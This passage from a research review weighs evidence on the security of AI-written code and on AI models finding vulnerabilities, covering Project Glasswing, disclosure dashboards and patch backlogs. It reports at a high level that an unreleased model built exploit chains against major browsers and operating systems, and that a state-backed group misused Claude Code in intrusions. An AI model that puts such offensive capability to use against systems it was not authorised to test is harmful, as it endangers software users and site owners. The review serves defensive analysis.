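Participants avoided an average of 1.81 out of five flaws without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences were not statistically significant, though the difference between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065). Jost and colleagues excluded seven people who admitted using AI when they had been told not to. Others may have done the same without admitting it, which would have made the groups' results more similar. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code whichever group they were in.

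Gemini seems to have helped most with passwords and database commands, and hardly at all with cross-site request forgery. Veracode found much the same pattern in its scans.

These newer trials show no sign of the harm that Perry and colleagues found, but the tasks differ too much to prove that better models are the reason. They also test assistants that answer questions or suggest code, not current agents. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) is an observational study of developers using an agent. Its researchers interviewed developers and watched them work with Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, but did not compare them with people working without one. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) does not study programmers. It compares 400 complete web applications that two agents built with and without security instructions, and traces the exposure it found to the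 agents' choice of libraries.

No controlled trial seems to have measured how well people supervise a current agent. This is a serious gap, because supervising an agent is becoming a large part of a programmer's job.

### How researchers tell who wrote the code

Public projects record every saved change, called a commit, and many AI agents leave a mark in that record. Some propose changes from their own accounts, and others add a line naming themselves as co-author. *LLMVul* (2026) treats these automatic marks as strong evidence that AI wrote the code, and a programmer's own note, such as "generated with ChatGPT", as slightly weaker evidence. Only 7,018 of the 321,000 commits it covers, or 2.2%, had either a mark or a note.

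The other 97.8% include some AI code, because a programmer can paste in a model's answer without leaving a trace. A study that treats unmarked commits as human therefore has AI code in its comparison group, which tends to hide any difference between AI and human code. Marked commits may also not be typical of AI-written code, since they come from particular tools and from people who don't mind showing that they used AI.

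Another approach is to guess from the style of the code. For *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a detector and applied it to 1,000 popular projects. On a test set that was half human and half AI, it was right 71.8% of the time. Its published precision and recall imply that it labelled about 29% of the human files as AI-written. At that rate, a project with no AI code would appear to be about 29% AI. The study's estimates for different programming languages run from 25% to 45%, so false alarms alone could account for the lowest. The human test files date from 2008 to 2010, so the error rate on modern code could be higher or lower.

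Wang and colleagues report that AI-introduced defects last longer when review is shallow. That is plausible, but the detector is too unreliable to establish it. Commit messages may be a better sign of AI authorship than the code. *Agent or Human?* (2026) reports that the typical Claude Code commit message is 73 words long, compared with 10 for people in the same projects.

### AI and human code in the same projects

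Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared code changes proposed by five AI agents with those proposed by humans from December 2024 to July 2025. A script searched the added lines for patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness, such as a password written into the program. It found at least one such pattern in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the humans' changes. Passwords and similar secrets accounted for much of the difference.

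The figure for Claude Code was 9.5%, but its typical change added or altered 495 lines, compared with 52 for a human's, so each change had many more chances to contain a match. Per line, agents and people differed negligibly. Text patterns are also a crude measure. An early version of the script mistook ordinary import statements for path traversal, which inflated the count for that weakness about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it.

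Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the best-matched comparison of AI and human code, in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They looked for comments that credit an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT", and identified the function or file each comment referred to. They checked samples by hand and confirmed 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files. They then paired the AI code with code of similar length from the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI, which largely keeps unmarked AI code out of the human group.

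CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. AI's advantage is smaller than these totals suggest, because the two most common types of alert, which concern unused code, account for about 70% of the gap by the study's percentages. High-risk alerts, which matter more for security, were almost equally common, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines of AI code and 0.52 per 1,000 lines of human code. AI code had more of them in C and JavaScript and fewer in Java and Python.

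Studies of bugs in general have similar findings. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that the commit just before a human bug fix in the same file was an AI commit less often than the agents' share of all commits would predict. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) links agents' changes to fewer later bugs than humans' changes. Neither result is specific to security, and people may give agents the safer jobs.

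By contrast, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports more high-severity vulnerabilities in AI code. Mao and colleagues suggest that such findings can conflict because developers select, edit and adapt raw model output before it becomes part of a real project. If so, equal vulnerability rates in finished projects partly reflect developers' work in fixing the model's code.

### Tracing published vulnerabilities back to AI

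Researchers can also start from known vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* takes a published advisory, finds the fix and traces the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced the flaw. It then looks for signs of AI tools. AppSec Labs' *AI wrote the code the CVE is still yours* reports that the project checks for more than 15 such signs, including bot email addresses.

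By 24 March 2026, the radar had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI, 43 of them of high or critical severity. The 78 are 0.17% of all the advisories scanned, but only 24% of the advisories came with a fix to trace. As a share of those, the 78 are about 0.7%.

Most of the errors probably make the count too low. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, calls it a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao's example is OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written. Most of the AI marks are gone from its history, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Other errors could make the count too high, because tracing can end at a commit that only moved the faulty line, and the radar relies on a language model to verify cases.

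The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. More AI code in use, more people looking for flaws, or more developers leaving the marks in place would each produce such a rise, even if the code were getting safer. The researchers can't calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how much of the code in these projects came from AI.

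One of the 78 cases is CVE-2026-33890, a flaw in an application called MyTube. A visitor who had not logged in could register a passkey, a login credential stored on the user's device, and gain an administrator's powers. The radar traces the flaw to code from Claude Code. On that evidence, the fault was in the model's code rather than in an unsafe setting chosen by an owner, because registering an administrator's credential should require an administrator to be logged in. The flaw reached a released version, so review either missed it or never took place. The radar's entry doesn't show which.

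### Do real projects fail as often as the tests predict?

Real projects show far lower rates of security flaws than the benchmarks do. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) scanned 7,703 public files credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT, and found a recognisable weakness in 12.1% of them. In benchmarks that use scanners, 40% or more of answers are typically insecure, and tests of both function and security on real repositories find flaws in most of the agents' working solutions.

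The benchmarks may still be right, because they deliberately use tasks where a flaw is likely. A scan of a finished project also misses many flaws that an attack would reveal, and developers may have removed others before saving the code.

The mix of tasks can even reverse the ranking of languages. Python was the safest of four languages in Veracode's test, but Schreiber and Tippe found weaknesses in 16% to 19% of Python files and only about 9% of JavaScript files. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how many flaws a company's own code contains.

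Benchmarks do seem to predict what happens when a programmer faces the same kind of task. In the trial by Jost and colleagues, 79% of the working applications that people wrote without AI were open to cross-site scripting. Models failed Veracode's tests for that weakness 82% to 87% of the time. The two tests differ, so the figures are close partly by luck, but people clearly find such tasks hard too. Few benchmarks include a human score, so readers can easily mistake a high failure rate for a fault peculiar to AI.

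Most of the repository evidence comes from code written in 2025 or earlier. The best joint scores have risen a good deal since then, so newer agents may do better in real projects as well.

### Review, scanning and the volume of code

The number of flaws that reach users depends on how much code a team ships, how many flaws each line contains and what share of them the team catches. AI can therefore increase the number of flaws by leading a team to ship more code, even if that code is as safe as a person's. In the trial by Sandoval and colleagues, students with an assistant produced 204 functions that compiled, and the others produced 139. The rate of severe weaknesses was nearly the same in both groups, but the students with an assistant produced 451 in total and the others 290.

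Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines of code a month with one serious flaw in every 2,000 lines, and review catches half of the flaws. An average of 2.5 flaws then reach users each month. If AI agents triple the output and nothing else changes, the average rises to 7.5. To bring it back to 2.5, reviewers would have to catch 83% of the flaws while reading three times as much code.

Review already shows signs of strain. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) report in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* that Claude contributed nearly 500,000 lines to one of Anthropic's public projects within a few weeks, and they doubt that people can review everything at that pace. Kraishan found that Claude Code's large changes waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for those of other agents.

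Liu and colleagues also ran static analysers on the code before and after 302,600 AI-marked commits. Depending on the tool, 7.5% to 14.8% of the commits introduced at least one issue, and 22.7% of the issues they tracked remained in the latest version. About nine in ten issues concerned style or maintenance rather than security, and the study did not compare the AI-marked commits with human-written ones.

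Even code that triggers a security alert may be harmless. In one of the study's examples, Copilot wrote a line that runs a command through the system's shell, which is dangerous if an outsider can influence the command. But the command was fixed text, so an attacker could not change it in the code as shown. A later commit, also written with Copilot's help, removed the risky pattern.

Scanning can keep up with the volume of code because scanning more of it costs little. But a scanner is unlikely to catch a flaw like MyTube's, because detecting it requires knowing which actions only an administrator may take. A second AI model could look for such flaws, and a separate security review did help in the benchmarks, at extra cost. When one person builds an application with an agent and publishes it without any of these checks, every flaw the agent leaves in the code reaches the users.

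## Vulnerabilities that AI has found in real software

Companies also use AI models to search existing software for vulnerabilities, much of it written before coding models existed. They announce large numbers of vulnerabilities, but those counted as "found" may be at different stages. A candidate is anything a model flags. A person or a test then has to confirm it, somebody has to report it to the software's maintainers, and the maintainers have to release a patch. Users remain exposed until they install the patch.

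### From single finds to Project Glasswing

Google announced one of the earliest finds in November 2024. Big Sleep, an agent from Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team, had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database program built into many phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day Google reported it to them, before it reached an official release. In July 2025, Google said Big Sleep had helped find another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about, and that the fix came before they could use it.

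By early 2026, AI models were finding many more vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, using standard tools and no special instructions. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were high- or critical-severity.

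Mozilla's result is among the best supported, because Mozilla both found and fixed the flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, it fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, though, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 271 were severe.

Public records show a rise too. Epoch AI found that severe CVEs from 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes only 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in the year. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities. Its count probably misses many flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products and recorded under their own names.

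### From candidate to patch

Anthropic (2026) also scans open-source software itself and publishes the results on a dashboard. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| A Claude model flagged it | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

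Only 1,862 of the reports followed an outside review, so the rows don't form a simple sequence. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, sometimes at their request. Up to 4,147 confirmed flaws had therefore not gone to maintainers after review. Some are probably duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

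The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That rate may not hold for all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking ones for review first. It may also overstate the share worth fixing, because Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if the maintainers already knew about the flaw or are unlikely to fix it.

Patching has been slow. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97. The company expected many more patches soon, because it normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. By November, 629 patches had been released. But even if all of them were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Some of the reports were surely wrong, since Anthropic had sent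 1,129 without full review, and it may have missed some fixes that maintainers released quietly, but neither seems likely to explain most of the missing patches.

Anthropic also says that high- and critical-severity flaws take two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that already have a patch. In May, only 75 of the 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported had one.

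VulnCheck gives a much lower number of fixes, 217, which *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats. The number comes from a separate list that Anthropic calls its ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found the same mismatch in September, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. By November, the ledger had gained 15 fixes and the dashboard 208. VulnCheck's claim that fixes have almost stopped therefore depends on the ledger being up to date, which seems doubtful because Garrity found it had gone months without an update. Anthropic should explain why the two counts differ.

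### When the finder can fix the code

Patching goes faster when an organisation searches its own software. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, through Claude Security, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Those customers had paid staff and didn't rely on volunteers to read vulnerability reports.

The British government had a similar experience. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* that teams at weekly events used several AI models to search public code from nine departments, and made 407 findings. Some were previously unknown flaws, and others were already known and had other protections around them. The departments fixed every critical and high-risk flaw that they judged exploitable, and saw no sign that anyone had exploited one. The article's details support only the claim that those flaws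 were fixed, although its opening describes hundreds as patched.

The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. Sorting the findings was the harder part, because agents produced them faster than people could check them.

### Browsers, operating systems and PHP

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased model had built in the laboratory, most of which needed little or no action by the victim. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) lists the fixes:

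| Product | What an attacker could have done | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Run code on a visitor's computer | 20 October |
| Safari | Read a visitor's data from other websites | 29 June |
| Android | Copy data from a stolen, locked phone | Anthropic says Google fixed it, but there is no public record |
| Windows | Crash some servers | April |
| Linux | Take control of some servers | 15 October |

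Anthropic also reported 62 critical or high-severity flaws in Chrome, all of which Google had fixed by 20 October. Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes, which is outside evidence that many of these flaws were real. There is much less evidence of how independently the model worked. Anthropic says the model needed initial prompting and little human involvement, but The Hacker News points out that the company does not specify what people did at each step.

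A week earlier, an OpenAI model had helped find one of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs nearly 70% of websites. Both flaws had existed for decades, and either could let an attacker take over a web server without a password, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). PHP's developers released a patch, and governments from the United States to Japan told website owners to install it or consider taking their sites down. Wikipedia took some services offline until it had installed the patch.

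After PHP's developers fixed the code, the owners of millions of websites still had to install the fix before attackers could exploit the flaws. Researchers at the security company Wiz said that showing the flaws were exploitable took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". Such complexity used to give website owners some extra time to install fixes, but models that can write difficult exploits will take much of that time away.

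### How good the reports are

Models tend to overrate severity. Of 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but agreed with the rating for only 1,094 (62.4%). Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Even when the flaw is real, an overrated report takes a maintainer's time away from more urgent work.

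Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos Preview in the spring. One was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier AI tools. By November, the maintainers had also judged that 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning service were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck.

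These rates are far worse than the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, partly because the scanning service leaves much of the checking to maintainers and partly because people and AI tools had already searched curl very thoroughly. If a model raises the same number of false alarms in every project, they make up a larger share of its reports where few real flaws remain. Curl is therefore a poor guide to what a typical project can expect now, but other projects may come to resemble it as they fix their easier flaws.

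Anthropic says that many maintainers are flooded with poor AI-written reports from other people, and that some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

#### Different models find different flaws

*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which Echo, a software security vendor, ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects with the same harness. The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and findings in code that an attacker couldn't reach, which left 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were found by just one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

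Many of the 446 findings were repeats, so the drop to 121 doesn't mean that 73% were wrong. The models had rated 55 of the 121 issues high or critical, but only 31 of those kept a high rating after further automated tests.

Echo concludes that an attacker using one model could find flaws that a defender using another would miss. That is plausible, but Echo should also have run each model twice. The flaws found in two runs of Mythos might overlap almost as little as those found in a run of Mythos and a run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In that case, a defender could get much of the benefit of using a second model by running the first one again.

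Either way, so little overlap suggests that these projects contain many more flaws. Ecologists use a formula to estimate how many species they missed in a survey from how often they saw the others. The same formula gives roughly 160 further issues when applied to Echo's counts. This estimate is very rough, since some of the 100 issues that only one model found may not be real, but a single scan that finds nothing is clearly weak evidence that software is safe.

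The price of a search did not reliably predict what it would find. Searching with Mythos cost $303, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. Mythos had the most valid findings overall. GLM-5.3 found some that the other two missed, but it was the worst at judging what an attacker could exploit. Echo's founders, whose business would benefit from the conclusion, use the results to argue that companies need help with checking and patching.

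#### Flaws that don't set off an alarm

Most publicly recorded flaws are of a kind that tools can confirm automatically. About 70% of the 95 CVEs on Anthropic's November dashboard are memory errors. These tools usually can't detect logic bugs, in which the program runs normally but breaks a rule its programmers had in mind. For example, MyTube let a stranger register an administrator's credential.

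Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. (A bug oracle is a tool that recognises a failure automatically.) The researchers tested the methods on past bugs and also looked for new ones. The simplest methods worked best, so small teams may not need elaborate systems to start searching.

The British teams seem to have learned the opposite lesson, because they got their strongest results by giving models narrow tasks within a structured process. The two findings may be compatible, since a simple request could be the best way to get a model to list suspected bugs, while a structured process helps to decide which ones are real. Confirming logic bugs is likely to remain slow because somebody has to know what the program was supposed to do.

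### The selection effect in success stories

Developers choose which finds to publicise and naturally pick impressive ones. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes how Anthropic's examples when it announced Mythos Preview included a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in the OpenBSD operating system. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities* mentions another, a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that automated tools had run into five million times without detecting.

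Such examples show that a model can find a difficult flaw, but not how often it does. A model could find the same five flaws in ten attempts or in 10,000. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know the number of attempts, the cost and the number of false alarms.

Publication rules also make patching look more common than it is, because developers usually wait for a fix before they describe a serious flaw in detail. Anthropic says vendors have since fixed the flaws used in all five of its October attacks, but only about 12% of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects have a patch.

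Attempts to debunk these stories can also have a selection problem. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test by AISLE, a company with its own AI bug-hunting business. AISLE gave eight models, some of them small, the piece of code that contained one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and all eight found it. But choosing the right piece of code from a whole operating system is a large part of the work. The models might also have reported flaws in code that had none, in which case finding this one would show little about their ability.

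In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this complaint. For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a short string calculated from the details of the finding. Any later change to the details would produce a different hash, so Anthropic can't secretly improve a finding before publishing it. However, the ledger had 7,349 entries in November, less than a fifth of the number of candidates, and it can't show how the models performed on the rest.

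### Attackers and defenders

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. Limiting access makes sense for exploiting vulnerabilities, where the model was well ahead of others, but much less sense for finding them. The British teams found that many models at or near the frontier were similarly good at scanning code, and anyone can download GLM-5.3.

Searching for flaws also takes less skill than it used to. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience found a flaw in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in WPIDE, an add-on that more than 40,000 WordPress sites use, and an outside security company validated it within a day. This is only one case, and people who try this and find nothing rarely publish an article about it. Otto also writes about security for a living, and one of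 the models suggested a promising kind of target. The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, which normally works only if an attacker can trick a logged-in user, so finding it does not show that a beginner could carry out a serious attack.

If many people can find flaws, keeping an unpatched flaw secret offers limited protection. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck also describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. The other finders were defenders, but attackers could have found the same flaws, so Anthropic's backlog of confirmed flaws is a risk even if nobody steals the list.

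There is still little public evidence that attackers are using the vulnerabilities that AI has found. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic, though some attacks may have gone unnoticed. In the best-known case of malicious use, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, a group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic said the attackers relied mainly on existing hacking tools rather than new vulnerabilities.

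Organisations that can fix their own code quickly, such as Mozilla, have benefited most clearly so far. Volunteer projects get many of the same reports but lack the staff to handle them, which delays fixes for every company that uses their software. Sending a patch with each report would help, but maintainers would still have to review it carefully. PatchBench showed that AI-written patches often stop a crash without removing the flaw.
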